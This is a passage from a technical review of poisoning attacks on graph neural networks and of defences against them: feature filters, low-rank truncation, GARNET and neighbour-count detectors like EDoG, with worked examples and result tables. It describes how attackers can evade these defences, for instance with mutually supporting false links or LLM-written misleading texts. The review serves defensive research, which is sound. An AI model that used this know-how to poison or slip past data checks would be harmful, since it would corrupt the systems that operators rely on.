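2. The defender can find this mark without a clean copy of the graph.
3. Acting on the mark removes more harm than useful structure.
4. An attacker who knows the defender's rule cannot do equal damage with links that lack the mark.

The attack should leave a mark, because the attacker deliberately picks pairs of nodes with few links and little in common structurally. The mark is useful only if it is rare among genuine links, but in a sparse citation network, many genuine links involve a paper with few citations, and some join papers with no shared neighbours.

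Different attacks leave different traces in the graph. Zhang and Zitnik suggested that GCN-SVD works against Nettack because many false links at a single node cause a disturbance that the defence can filter out. Structack gives each chosen node in a citation network only one false link, so a defender cannot count on the same disturbance.

Without a clean copy of the graph, identifying a false link can be impossible in principle. Adding the false link between papers 1 and 7 makes the seven-paper graph symmetrical. Swapping paper 1 with paper 4 and paper 7 with paper 5 gives the same set of links, but exchanges the false link with the genuine one between papers 4 and 5. Any method that uses only the links must therefore score the two equally. Large graphs are rarely symmetrical in this way, and with a 5% budget most of the graph is still genuine, so the defender can learn what a normal link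 looks like. But a genuine bridge between two communities will always resemble the links that Structack adds.

Whether removing suspicious links does more good than harm depends partly on what share of the links are false. With a 5% budget, Cora has 5,069 genuine links and 253 false ones. A defence that removes 90% of the false links and 10% of the genuine ones would delete 228 false links and 507 genuine ones, so more than two-thirds of the deleted links would be genuine. This could still be worthwhile, because a well-chosen false link may do much more harm than the loss of a typical genuine one. Reducing the weight of suspicious links instead of deleting them would make mistakes less harmful.

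Knowing the rule may not help the attacker much, because the properties that make Structack's links conspicuous also make them harmful. An attacker who avoids conspicuous links therefore does less damage.

In Structack's own tests on Cora and Polblogs, random links did nearly 60% as much damage to the GCN's accuracy as links chosen by degree and community. Links between nearby nodes might do less damage, because most random links, like the chosen ones, join distant nodes. Attackers might also adapt to defences that read links, as they can to those that read features. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) found that attackers who know about GCN-Jaccard can get past it by linking nodes that have some features in common.

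### Would comparing features catch the same links?

Even if all four premises hold, a defender might not need structure. Structack's attacker cannot see the features, so it cannot avoid linking nodes whose features are very different. In a homophilic graph, the attack makes such pairs more likely, because it tends to join nodes with different labels, whose features also tend to differ. A defence like GNNGuard could then catch many of the false links using evidence the attacker could not manipulate.

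This objection is serious, and it may well be right for many citation networks. Where good features are available, a structure-aware defence should have to outperform a feature-based one or catch links that the feature-based one misses. But comparing features fails in several situations.

Node features may be missing or uninformative, as in Polblogs. Some social and payment networks have the same problem when the operator holds little data about each account or is not allowed to use it.

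The features may also be false. Someone who opens a fake account writes its profile and can copy the interests of the people it will befriend. GANI, an attack that adds fake nodes, lowered the accuracy of a model protected by GCN-Jaccard from 83.6% to 78.4% when it increased the number of nodes in Cora by 5%, while five other attacks left accuracy above 81%.

Finally, neighbours joined by a genuine link may have little in common, like the yeast paper and the statistics paper. In graphs like Chameleon and Squirrel, where linked nodes often have different labels, a defence that treats dissimilar neighbours as suspect could remove much of the useful structure.

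### Attacks on links and texts across ten datasets

Older tests of feature-based defences mostly used word counts as features. Lei and colleagues repeated them with features from modern language models, which turn a text into numbers that reflect its meaning. They used ten datasets in which every node has a text: four citation networks, a network of Wikipedia articles, two social networks and three networks of products. They compared ordinary GNNs, defended GNNs and models that use a large language model to classify nodes directly.

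Lei and colleagues poisoned the graphs with an attack similar to DICE that favours nodes with few links. It uses labels but ignores features, so it is a reasonable stand-in for the attacker in the objection, although Structack uses less information. On average, half the changes add links and half remove them, and no filter can restore a removed link. They describe a budget of 30% of the links, though the captions of their results give 20%. Either is far more than the 5% in the Structack tests. The results cover seven of the datasets, with 10% of nodes used for training and each figure averaged over three random splits.

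Feature quality made a very large difference. The next table compares word counts with features from RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Cosine-GCN deletes links between nodes whose features have low cosine similarity and otherwise works like GCN-Jaccard.

| Accuracy on Cora (%) | Word counts, clean | Word counts, attacked | RoBERTa, clean | RoBERTa, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.2 | 64.6 | 84.0 | 69.6 |
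| GCN-Jaccard | 80.6 | 61.2 | 83.5 | 69.8 |
| Cosine-GCN | 79.5 | 65.1 | 83.3 | 79.9 |
| GNNGuard | 80.3 | 65.7 | 83.2 | 79.9 |
| EvenNet | 82.9 | 72.3 | 84.1 | 80.8 |

With word counts as features, the three feature-based defences barely helped or made things worse, and they lowered accuracy on the clean graph by 3 to 4 points. With RoBERTa features, GNNGuard and Cosine-GCN recovered most of the lost accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by less than a point. Good features evidently help to defend against an attack that ignores features. Both defences did even better on Pubmed and on History, a network of books. On History, the attack lowered the GCN's accuracy from 83.6% to 68.5%, but GNNGuard's only from 83.9% to 83.5%.

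Unlike Cosine-GCN and GNNGuard, GCN-Jaccard did worse than the undefended GCN. Its average rank for accuracy on the attacked graphs was 14.3 out of 17 models, compared with 11.0 for the GCN, 7.0 for Cosine-GCN and 5.1 for GNNGuard. Its formula suits lists of words better than dense rows of numbers, but that can't fully explain the result, because GCN-Jaccard also did worse than the GCN when the features were word counts.

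EvenNet had the best average rank, 1.6. It combines data only from nodes an even number of steps away, so a false neighbour cannot affect a node directly, and it does not judge individual links. But some of its lead may come from the design of the attack. On Instagram, which has two labels, EvenNet's accuracy rose from 67% on the clean graph to 81% on the attacked one, probably because the attacker used labels to join nodes with opposite labels. Two nodes that are two false links apart would then have the same label, which EvenNet can use. Structack, an attack that does not use labels, would not leak them in this way.

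Another weakness of the test is that the attack hardly affected the GCN on Citeseer or the Wikipedia network, so the ranks for those two datasets mainly reflect ordinary accuracy. Cora, Pubmed and History provide the clearest evidence.

Lei and colleagues then attacked the texts instead of the links, using a language model to replace them with misleading ones. This exposed a weakness of defences that rely on features. In an evasion test, they replaced the texts of 40% of the test nodes. On Cora, with RoBERTa features, the undefended GCN still classified 81% of nodes correctly, compared with only 52% for GNNGuard. The GCN could compensate for a false text by using the node's neighbours, while GNNGuard gave those neighbours less weight because they no longer resembled the node.

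In a poisoning test that replaced the texts of 80% of the training nodes, GNNGuard scored only 4 points below the GCN on Cora, but its accuracy on Citeseer fell to 18%, compared with 69% for the GCN. It scored the same 18% with all three kinds of features tested, which suggests that training had failed completely.

Models reportedly face a trade-off between resisting attacks on links and resisting attacks on text, though the evidence is stronger for evasion than for poisoning. GRAND, which randomly drops nodes' features during training, had an average rank of 5.4 against poisoned links, about the same as GNNGuard. Its average rank against poisoned text was 2.1, the best of any model.

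Lei and colleagues also tried to avoid the trade-off by checking for both false texts and false links. Their system, SFT-auto, trains a large language model to recognise texts that do not fit their surroundings. If a node's text looks suspicious, the system ignores it and classifies the node from its neighbours alone. If more than half of a node's neighbours are dissimilar to it, the system keeps the node's text and ignores the dissimilar neighbours. In the evasion test with false texts, SFT-auto classified 65% of Citeseer nodes correctly, compared with 44% for a similar model without these checks. With false links, it scored 74%, compared with 72%. They did not report poisoning results for SFT-auto.

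Even good features do not cleanly separate links within a category from links between categories. On Photo, a network of photography products, a threshold on RoBERTa features that removed 80% of the links between products in different categories also removed 60% of the links between products in the same category. This is a large loss for Photo, where links matter a lot.

### Features from large language models

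*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (March 2026) examined how much language models help when the training data is poisoned. It combined eight ways of producing features from text with three types of GNN, making 24 models, and compared them with the same GNNs using older features such as word counts. The tests covered six attacks on links and three on text. One of the four datasets, Tape-arxiv23, contains only papers from 2023 or later, to reduce the chance that the language models had already seen them.

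Better features made the models more robust even without a defence. When Metattack altered 20% of the links, a GCN using older features lost 14.0% of its accuracy on Pubmed and 11.6% on Tape-arxiv23. With features from TAPE, the losses were 8.8% and 4.2%. TAPE prompts GPT-3.5 to explain which subject a paper belongs to, then trains a smaller language model on the paper and the explanation.

However, on Pubmed, features from LLaMA-2 led to a larger loss (16.9%) than the older features did. The tests of targeted attacks also left out every node with ten links or fewer, so they don't show whether the benefit holds for low-degree nodes, which are the easiest to attack.

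The study then added a simple defence, which removes links between nodes whose language-model features have low cosine similarity. The table shows the results for a GCN with TAPE features.

| Accuracy (%) | Cora | Pubmed | Ogbn-products | Tape-arxiv23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph, no defence | 81.7 | 93.1 | 85.9 | 74.5 |
| After Metattack (20%), no defence | 78.0 | 84.9 | 84.3 | 71.3 |
| After Metattack (20%), with defence | 77.9 | 94.2 | 86.3 | 74.9 |

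On three of the four datasets, the defended model did better on the attacked graph than the undefended model did on the clean one. The defence evidently removed some genuine but unhelpful links as well as false ones.

On Pubmed, this result is probably due more to the texts than to the defence. GraphSAGE, a GNN that keeps each node's own data separate from its neighbours' data, scored 94.1% on the same attacked graph without removing any links. TAPE's features seem to identify a paper's subject so well that the model hardly needs citations. Where that is true, false links are a minor threat and almost any method of ignoring them will work.

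Cora is harder to defend. The model lost almost 4 points there under attack, and the defence recovered none of them. With features from another language model, E5-Large, the defence recovered about 1 point of a similar loss. It also depends on a well-chosen threshold. The best value varies with the graph's homophily, which a defender who has only a poisoned copy cannot measure exactly.

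## Keeping only the broad pattern of the links

When features are missing or false, a defender can still check how well each link fits the rest of the graph. Members of a community link to many of the same nodes, so a few broad patterns can describe much of the table of links. A false link between two communities fits these patterns badly. Low-rank defences keep the broad patterns and discard or shrink the rest.

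Most of these methods date from 2020 to 2023. In October 2026, Mafi and colleagues still named two of them, GCN-SVD and Pro-GNN, as leading examples of defences that use a graph's spectrum (the strengths of its patterns).

### Splitting a table of links into patterns

Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites a table A as a sum of simple patterns:

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a list with one number per node. The pattern uvᵀ is a table whose entry for nodes i and j is i's number in u times j's number in v. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the patterns' strengths, from strongest to weakest. The rank of A is the number of patterns with nonzero strength.

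A rank-r approximation keeps the r strongest patterns and drops the others. No other table of rank r is closer to A when measured by the sum of squared differences between entries.

A fully linked group of m nodes, self-links included, can be described by a single pattern with strength m. A graph made of separate groups like this has one pattern per group, however many nodes it contains. Real communities have missing links inside them and some links between them, so a real graph usually has high rank. It is still close to low rank when a few patterns are much stronger than the rest.

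Suppose a graph has two fully linked groups, nodes 1 to 3 and nodes 4 to 6. Its table has rank 2, and both singular values are 3. An attacker then links nodes 3 and 4. The singular values become 3.41, 2.73, 0.73 and 0.59, so a single false link has raised the rank to 4. Keeping the two strongest patterns changes the entries as follows:

| Pair of nodes | Attacked graph | Rank-2 approximation |
|---|---|---|
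| Genuine links (within a group) | 1 | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| False link (3 and 4) | 1 | 0.56 |
| Node 3 with 5 or 6, and node 4 with 1 or 2 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Node 1 or 2 with 5 or 6 | 0 | −0.11 |

The approximation nearly halves the false link and hardly changes the genuine ones. It also creates small entries where no link existed, some of them negative. Storing these extra entries takes a lot of memory on a large graph. Pubmed has about 44,000 links, but a full table for its 19,717 nodes has 389 million entries.

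A genuine bridge between the two groups would also shrink to 0.56.

### GCN-SVD: truncating once before training

*All You Need Is Low (Rank)* (Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues, 2020) proposed the defence now known as GCN-SVD or SVD-GCN, which trains an ordinary GCN on a rank-r approximation of the table of links. The original version also made a low-rank approximation of the table of features, but separately, so the features did not affect which links were kept.

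Entezari and colleagues designed the truncation defence after studying Nettack, which changed the weak patterns of a graph much more than the strong ones. In their tests, Nettack made d + 2 changes around a target of degree d. These changes form a star, and the strongest pattern in a star of n links has strength √n. They therefore expected truncation to remove the attack whenever the weakest pattern they kept was stronger than √(d + 2). They estimated that, when they kept ten patterns, fewer than 0.4% of nodes in each graph had too many links for this to work.

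The condition is only a rule of thumb. In the six-node example, the false link by itself has a strength of 1, well below the genuine patterns' strength of 3, yet more than half of it remains.

Their tests used 40 targets per graph and let Nettack change both links and features. GCN-SVD kept ten patterns.

| Targets classified correctly (%) | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, clean graph | 83 | 82 | 90 |
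| GCN, after Nettack | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| GCN-SVD, clean graph | 80 | 76 | 84 |
| GCN-SVD, after Nettack | 64 | 59 | 62 |
| GCN-SVD, after LowBlow | 31 | 35 | 38 |

LowBlow, their own attack on the defence, moves Nettack's changes into the strong patterns, but it noticeably altered the distribution of degrees. When they allowed only changes that preserved this distribution, the attack again affected mainly weak patterns. They concluded that truncation defends against unnoticeable attacks in general, which is too strong a conclusion because they had tried only one way of building such an attack. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* later adapted attacks to GCN-SVD and noted that small changes to the links can greatly alter the singular vectors, the lists u and v.

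### Pro-GNN: learning a low-rank graph during training

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, similarly found that Metattack quickly raised the rank of the table of links, and that removing its false links lowered the rank faster than removing genuine ones. But they found that truncating the table once, before training, gave little protection against heavy attacks of this kind.

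Their defence, Pro-GNN, learns a new table of links S while it trains the GCN. It looks for the S and the model weights that minimise

‖A − S‖² + α‖S‖₁ + β‖S‖\* + λF + γL

The terms do the following:

- ‖A − S‖² is the sum of squared differences between the two tables. It keeps S close to the links the defender received.
- ‖S‖₁ adds up the sizes of all the entries. Keeping it small pushes weak entries to zero, which makes the table sparse.
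- ‖S‖\* adds up the singular values, which pushes weak patterns to zero and so lowers the rank.
- F measures how much the features of linked nodes differ, after adjusting for degree.
- L is the GCN's error on the labelled nodes.

α, β, λ and γ set the weight of each term. The method starts with S equal to the attacked table, then alternates between updating S and training the model. Each update lowers every singular value by a fixed amount, stopping at zero, and then does the same to every entry of S. In the six-node example, lowering the singular values by 0.8 would remove the two weak patterns and weaken the two strong ones.

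Jin and colleagues also tested Pro-GNN-fs, a variant that leaves out F. This variant no longer compares the features of linked nodes, but features and labels still influence S through the training error L.

In separate tests of α, β, γ and λ, the low-rank term protected accuracy best. When the attacker had changed few links, learning the graph and the model together worked better than cleaning the graph first.

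Pro-GNN's main drawback is slow training. It has to decompose the whole table again at every update of S, and in a later comparison, training on Cora took more than 18 hours.

### ELR-GNN: a cheaper way to learn the graph

Alchihabi, En and Guo (2023), in *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks*, avoided these repeated decompositions. Their method, ELR-GNN, finds the d strongest patterns once and keeps their strengths fixed. During training it adjusts only the numbers that the patterns assign to nodes, rebuilds the table from them and deletes entries below a threshold. It minimises

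L + a‖A − Ã‖² + b‖Λ‖²

where L is again the training error and Ã is the rebuilt table after scaling by degree. Λ holds the nodes' numbers, each multiplied by the square root of its pattern's strength. Like Pro-GNN-fs, the method uses features and labels only through the training error.

The formula for rebuilding the table, ΛΛᵀ, is correct only if u and v are identical in every pattern, but in some patterns of an undirected graph they have opposite signs. For a hub whose nine neighbours have no other links, the two strongest patterns should reproduce the links exactly. ΛΛᵀ instead gives each genuine link a weight of 0 and links the nine neighbours to one another with a weight of 1/3. Training may partly correct this, because the second term pulls the table back towards the links the defender received.

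Alchihabi and colleagues used Jin and colleagues' data splits and their accuracy figures for the other methods. The table shows results for a clean graph and for Metattack with budgets of 5% and 25%. Pro-GNN has no results for Polblogs, which has no features to compare.

| Accuracy (%) | Cora, clean | Cora, 5% | Cora, 25% | Polblogs, clean | Polblogs, 5% | Polblogs, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
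| GCN | 83.5 | 76.6 | 47.5 | 95.7 | 73.1 | 49.2 |
| GCN-SVD | 80.6 | 78.4 | 52.1 | 95.3 | 89.1 | 48.7 |
| Pro-GNN-fs | 83.4 | 82.8 | 56.5 | 93.2 | 93.3 | 63.2 |
| Pro-GNN | 83.0 | 82.3 | 69.7 | – | – | – |
| ELR-GNN | 80.7 | 80.5 | 76.7 | 95.9 | 94.5 | 76.7 |

At the 5% budget, GCN-SVD recovered 16 of the 23 points lost on Polblogs but only 2 of the 7 lost on Cora. Polblogs probably suits truncation better because it is dense and has only two political camps, so it is closer to the ideal low-rank graph.

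Comparing features made no difference on Cora with 5% of the links altered, where Pro-GNN and Pro-GNN-fs did equally well. With 25% altered, it raised accuracy by 13 points. Jin and colleagues also tested a GCN that ignored the links completely. It scored 62.1% on Cora, which was higher than GCN-SVD and Pro-GNN-fs scored with 25% of the links altered.

ELR-GNN did best at the 25% budget and was much faster than Pro-GNN. On Cora it took 119 seconds, including the initial decomposition, compared with 65 seconds for GCN-SVD and 67,050 seconds for Pro-GNN. It also beat every other method against Nettack on Cora and Citeseer, by about 4 and 6 points respectively when the attacker made five changes per target.

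### GARNET: rebuilding links from the broad pattern

In *GARNET*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) argued that truncation discards too much of the genuine graph. When they kept 50 patterns, the GCN's accuracy on the clean Cora graph fell from 81.4% to 73.9%, and it rose again as they kept more. The loss depends partly on tuning, since Jin and colleagues chose the number of patterns separately for each test and lost only 3 points.

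GARNET uses the broad patterns to decide which nodes belong close together, then builds a new sparse graph:

1. Find the strongest patterns in the table of links after the GCN's usual scaling by degree. The tests used 50 patterns for small graphs and 500 for large ones.
2. Use each node's numbers in these patterns as its coordinates, giving stronger patterns more weight.
3. Link each node to its nearest neighbours in these coordinates, usually 30 to 50 of them.
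4. Delete the least useful of these links and train a GNN on what remains.

To judge which links are useful, Deng and colleagues treat the coordinates as data that an unknown graph has produced and look for the graph that makes them most likely. The quantity to maximise is

log det Θ − tr(VVᵀΘ)/r

where V holds the coordinates, r is the number of patterns and Θ is a table built from the new graph's links and degrees. The first part rewards a well-connected graph, and the second penalises links between distant nodes. In practice, the method simply deletes links longer than a set threshold.

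The main tests built the graph from links alone. Adding features to the coordinates raised accuracy on clean graphs but usually lowered it slightly on attacked ones.

| Accuracy (%) | Cora, clean | Cora, Metattack (20%) | Cora, Nettack (5 changes) | Pubmed, Nettack (5 changes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 | 66.7 |
| GCN-SVD | 73.9 | 62.4 | 60.3 | 79.6 |
| Pro-GNN | 78.6 | 72.3 | 65.4 | 71.9 |
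| GARNET | 79.6 | 73.9 | 67.0 | 86.1 |

GARNET's lead over Pro-GNN on Cora is no larger than the spread between repeated runs. It has a clearer advantage on Pubmed and on graphs where linked nodes often have different labels. On Chameleon, Metattack with a 20% budget left an undefended model with 53.2% accuracy. Truncation lowered this to 45.1%, while GARNET raised it to 60.0%. Deng and colleagues blamed the drop on truncation's negative entries, like the −0.11 in the six-node example, which they said interfered with the type of GNN they used there.

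GARNET produces a sparse graph, so it also works on networks for which GCN-SVD and Pro-GNN run out of memory. On ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, a scalable attack that changed 25% of the links lowered a GCN's accuracy from 70.7% to 45.2%. GARNET raised accuracy to 61.3% in 40 minutes, while GNNGuard took over two hours to raise it to 47.5%.

An error in a proof weakens the theoretical case for linking nearby nodes. Deng and colleagues argue that genuine links must be short because their squared lengths add up to at most a quarter of the number of patterns, but their proof omits a division by the square root of each node's degree. If only the strongest pattern is used, the limit should be 0.25, but for a hub with nine neighbours that have no other links, the squared lengths add up to 2. A node with few links can therefore be far from a hub it genuinely links to.

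The GARNET paper tested how well the method recovered the graph after Metattack, but on only five random nodes in Cora. The rebuilt graph contained 94% of the nodes that had originally been within two links of these five. About a third of the nodes it placed within two links had not originally been that close.

### GCN-LFR and the stability of broad patterns

All these methods assume that an attack leaves the strong patterns mostly intact. *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chang, Rong and colleagues, 2021) showed that this depends on which nodes the attacker links.

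They studied the table of links after scaling by degree. Each pattern in this table has an eigenvalue between −1 and 1, which is its strength with a sign attached. Patterns with positive eigenvalues are called low-frequency, and those with eigenvalues near 1 assign similar numbers to linked nodes. If an attacker links nodes a and b, a pattern's eigenvalue λ changes by about

2xₐx_b − λ(xₐ² + x_b²)

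where xₐ and x_b are the two nodes' numbers in the pattern. For λ close to 1, this is roughly −(xₐ − x_b)². A false link between nodes with similar numbers therefore hardly affects the pattern, but one between nodes on opposite sides of it can change it considerably. Two communities often lie on opposite sides.

Chang and colleagues derived a "robust interval" of eigenvalues within which low-frequency patterns change less than high-frequency ones. The proof assumes that no pattern contains a negative number. Taken literally, this rules out any graph in which two different nodes share a link, so the formula above is a better guide than the theorem. About 40% of the low-frequency eigenvalues they checked numerically fell within the interval.

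Their defence, GCN-LFR, trains two models that share the same weights. One is an ordinary GCN. The other uses only low-frequency patterns and learns how heavily to rely on each. The combined objective is

(1 − α) × error of the GCN + α × error of the low-frequency model

Each training step updates one of the two models, chosen at random with these proportions as probabilities. Only the GCN makes the final predictions, and it still uses all the links, including false ones. The decomposition adds some work before training but none afterwards.

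With one change per target, Nettack left a GCN with 35% accuracy on Cora. GCN-LFR raised this to 80%, compared with 70% for GCN-SVD. On Citeseer, GCN-SVD did better, with 82.5% compared with 77.5% for GCN-LFR. Against Metattack on Cora, GCN-LFR reached 77.7%, compared with 70.1% for the undefended GCN and 77.3% for Pro-GNN.

GCN-LFR did less well when Deng and colleagues tested it with five changes per target. It scored 53.7% on Cora, slightly below the undefended GCN's 55.7%. But against Metattack with a 20% budget, it raised accuracy from 56.3% to 65.4%.

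### Would these defences remove Structack's links?

The evidence that attacks raise the rank comes from Nettack and Metattack. None of the tests of GCN-SVD, Pro-GNN, ELR-GNN, GARNET or GCN-LFR used Structack, so any claim about whether its links also raise the rank is an inference.

Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network*, use a standard estimate of how altered links change a pattern. Adding one link to the unscaled table changes the pattern's eigenvalue by about 2xₐx_b. In the six-node example, the estimate moves the two strong values from 3 to 3.33 and 2.67, close to the true values of 3.41 and 2.73.

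Nodes of low centrality usually have small numbers in the strongest patterns. If two such nodes belong to different communities, a pattern in which one has a large number will often have a number near zero for the other. The product xₐx_b is then tiny, so a false link between them should barely affect the strong patterns. Truncation should also remove most of the link, because its remaining weight is the sum of these products over the patterns kept, each multiplied by its pattern's eigenvalue.

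The arrangement of Structack's links should also help the defender. Its 253 false links on Cora all join separate pairs of nodes, so considered alone they form 506 patterns, each with a strength of 1. If an attacker instead attached all 253 links to a single node, they would form just two patterns, each with a strength of about 16. Truncation works best against changes like Structack's, which are spread over many weak patterns.

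The closest available evidence comes from tests with random links, and the results are mixed. Alchihabi and colleagues added 20% to 100% more links at random. As the number of false links grew, GCN-SVD remained accurate on Polblogs, but its accuracy fell considerably on Cora and Citeseer. These budgets are much larger than Structack's usual 5%, and random links often involve well-connected nodes, so the results may understate how well truncation would work against Structack.

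Defences that first scale the table by degree, such as GARNET and GCN-LFR, may be less effective against Structack, because this scaling gives low-degree neighbours so much influence in a GCN. Under Chang and colleagues' formula, low-frequency patterns also appear vulnerable to links between communities, which Structack tends to add.

### Genuine nodes on the periphery

The reasons to expect truncation to remove Structack's links also apply to many genuine links. Suppose the six-node graph has no false link but has a seventh node linked only to node 1. The rank-2 approximation reduces the weight of that genuine link from 1 to 0.55, almost exactly the weight the false link kept. Truncation also links node 7 to nodes 2 and 3 with a weight of 0.47 each. This may do no harm, and could even help, if the whole group has the same label.

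A small group far from the main communities can lose more. If the six-node graph also contained a separate pair of linked nodes, their pattern would have a strength of 2. The two larger groups each have a strength of 3, so a rank-2 approximation would delete the pair's link completely. A GCN would then have to classify each node in the pair from its own features alone.

Peripheral nodes attached to a large hub are less likely to lose their links to truncation. Not counting self-links, a hub with 100 neighbours that have no other links produces two patterns of strength 10, while a fully linked group of ten nodes produces one of strength 9. Truncation would therefore keep the hub's links before the group's.

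Scaling by degree changes this order. In the scaled table, the strongest pattern in every separate group has strength 1, whatever the group's size. Small groups are then no longer the first to disappear, but their patterns may displace those that distinguish larger communities.

The published tests give little evidence of how much accuracy peripheral nodes lose. When testing Nettack on the citation networks, Jin, Alchihabi, Deng and their colleagues all chose targets with more than ten links. Overall accuracy on clean graphs is a rough guide. In Jin and colleagues' tests, GCN-SVD lowered it by 2.9 points on Cora and 3.8 on Pubmed, but by only 0.4 on the much denser Polblogs. Nodes with few links could have lost more than these averages. Keeping more patterns would restore some of the genuine links, but also more of the false ones.

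## Judging each link by its shared neighbours

Low-rank methods process the whole table of links at once. A simpler check takes one link at a time and counts the neighbours its two nodes share. Such counts come from link prediction, where they are used to guess which unlinked nodes will become linked, as when a social network suggests friends. A defender can compute the same counts for existing links and treat the links with the lowest counts as suspicious.

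### Three scores worked by hand

If N(x) is the set of node x's neighbours, the usual scores for a link between x and y are:

- **Common neighbours:** |N(x) ∩ N(y)|, the number of neighbours the two nodes share.
- **Neighbourhood Jaccard:** |N(x) ∩ N(y)| / |N(x) ∪ N(y)|, which is GCN-Jaccard's formula with neighbours in place of words.
- **Adamic-Adar:** Σ 1/log d_z, summed over the shared neighbours z, where d_z is the degree of z. A shared neighbour with few links counts for more than a shared hub.

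In the seven-paper graph with the false link between papers 1 and 7, paper 2's neighbours are papers 1, 3 and 4, and paper 3's are papers 1, 2 and 4. Papers 2 and 3 therefore share papers 1 and 4 as neighbours, both of which have degree 3.

| Link | Type | Common neighbours | Jaccard | Adamic-Adar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | genuine | 2 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/log 3 = 1.82 |
| 4 and 5 | genuine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
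| 1 and 7 | false | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any threshold that removes the false link also removes the genuine one between papers 4 and 5. Losing that link may do little harm, because it joins a genetics paper to a statistics paper.

Other mistakes do more harm. A paper with only one link cannot share a neighbour with the paper at the other end, so its link always scores 0. If Structack then joins it to a distant paper, both of its links will usually score 0, and deleting every link that scores 0 would cut the paper off completely. Structack is designed to pick papers like this.

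Nearly all the false links should score 0 on the citation networks. Structack gives each chosen node there only one false link, so any neighbour shared by the two ends must be a genuine neighbour of both. The two nodes would then have been at distance 2 before the attack, and Structack avoids such close pairs. The problem is that many genuine links also score 0.

### Crypto'Graph: counting neighbours across two private graphs

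A defender who holds only some of the links will miss some shared neighbours. For example, if one organisation knows only that paper 2 is linked to papers 1 and 3, and another knows only that paper 1 is linked to paper 3, neither can see that papers 2 and 3 share paper 1 as a neighbour.

*Crypto'Graph* (Azogagh, Birba and colleagues, 2023) lets two organisations count shared neighbours without revealing their links to each other. Each has a secret number, α or β, and together they turn every neighbour z into the code g^(αβz), where g is a public value. The same neighbour gets the same code whichever organisation encrypts it first. The organisations count matching codes to find the number of shared neighbours, and can also calculate Jaccard similarity. Each then deletes any of its links that score below a threshold it chooses.

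The protocol scored every pair of nodes in Polblogs in six minutes, compared with more than two hours for an earlier method. Its security proof assumes that both organisations follow the protocol.

Azogagh and colleagues tested the defence only on Polblogs, against two targeted attacks (Nettack and IG-FGSM) and DICE. GNNs were usually more accurate when the organisations cleaned their graphs together than when each worked alone. The advantage shrank as the organisations had more links in common.

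These results are weak evidence about sparse graphs, because Polblogs is dense and two genuinely linked blogs have many chances to share a neighbour. The main comparisons also used the thresholds that gave the best accuracy, and a real defender would have to choose thresholds some other way.

The DICE results are odd too, because the attack slightly improved accuracy, whereas in the Structack tests it lowered a GCN's accuracy on Polblogs by 12 points. Azogagh and colleagues suggested that DICE may have added likely links that were missing, but DICE is designed to join nodes with different labels.

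### EDoG: three detectors in one

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *EDoG*, combined link prediction with two other ways of finding false links:

1. **Link prediction.** A model learns to tell linked pairs from unlinked ones. It uses common neighbours, neighbourhood similarity, distance, degrees, feature similarity and a score from a GCN. Existing links that look like unlinked pairs are suspicious.
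2. **Graph generation.** A second model learns to rebuild small parts of the graph one link at a time. Links that it considers unlikely are suspicious. Before training it, the defender can use link prediction to filter out the most suspicious half of the links.
3. **Outlier detection.** A third model looks for links whose surroundings are unusual, such as a node whose neighbours belong to many different classes. It uses classes predicted by a GNN, as well as betweenness.

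EDoG averages the results of graph generation with and without the filter. It adds outlier detection only when the degrees of the two linked nodes total more than 6. It uses features and predicted classes as well as links, so it is not purely structure-aware.

The tests measured detection by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen false link looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The test graphs were Cora, Citeseer and Rule. Rule is a company's private graph of 719 transaction rules, with links between rules that are often triggered together.

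The paper's abstract reports AUC above 0.8 against four attacks without any knowledge of the attack. The detailed results, averaged over the three graphs, reach that level for only two of them:

| AUC | One false link | Several at the target | Several near the target | Metattack (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz similarity | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| EDoG | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Against Metattack, the only untargeted attack of the four, EDoG scored 0.97 on the Rule graph but only 0.69 on Cora and 0.52 on Citeseer, so the average depends heavily on Rule. Simply counting common neighbours did almost as well on the two citation networks, scoring 0.65 on Cora and 0.51 on Citeseer.

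Results for single false links also give a rough estimate of how many genuine links join nodes with no shared neighbours. On Cora, common neighbours and Adamic-Adar had the same AUC, 0.769, most likely because every false link scored 0 on both measures. If so, only ties with genuine links that also scored 0 would lower the AUC, which counts each tie as half a success. Those links would make up 2 × (1 − 0.769), or about 46%, of the genuine links in Cora.

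If that estimate is right, deleting every link with no shared neighbours after a 5% Structack attack would remove almost all of the 253 false links, along with about 2,300 genuine ones. The score is therefore too crude to justify deleting links by itself, but it could help a defender choose which links to inspect.

On Citeseer, counting common neighbours scored only 0.31 for single false links. The score could not have fallen below 0.5 if all the false links had joined nodes with no shared neighbours, so the attacker must often have joined nodes that did share some. Structack's links should be easier to find than these.

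### False links that support one another

An attacker who adds several links to one node can make them look genuine. Suppose the attacker in the seven-paper graph links paper 1 to both paper 6 and paper 7. Papers 1 and 7 then share paper 6 as a neighbour, and papers 1 and 6 share paper 7. Both false links now score higher than the genuine link between papers 4 and 5.

Xu and colleagues called this the "collective power of malicious edges". They tested it with an attack that could add as many false links to the target as the target already had links, so high-degree targets received more false links. The table gives AUC for this attack.

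| Detector and graph | Degree 1–5 | Degree 5–10 | Degree 11–15 | Degree over 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link prediction, Cora | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Link prediction, Citeseer | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
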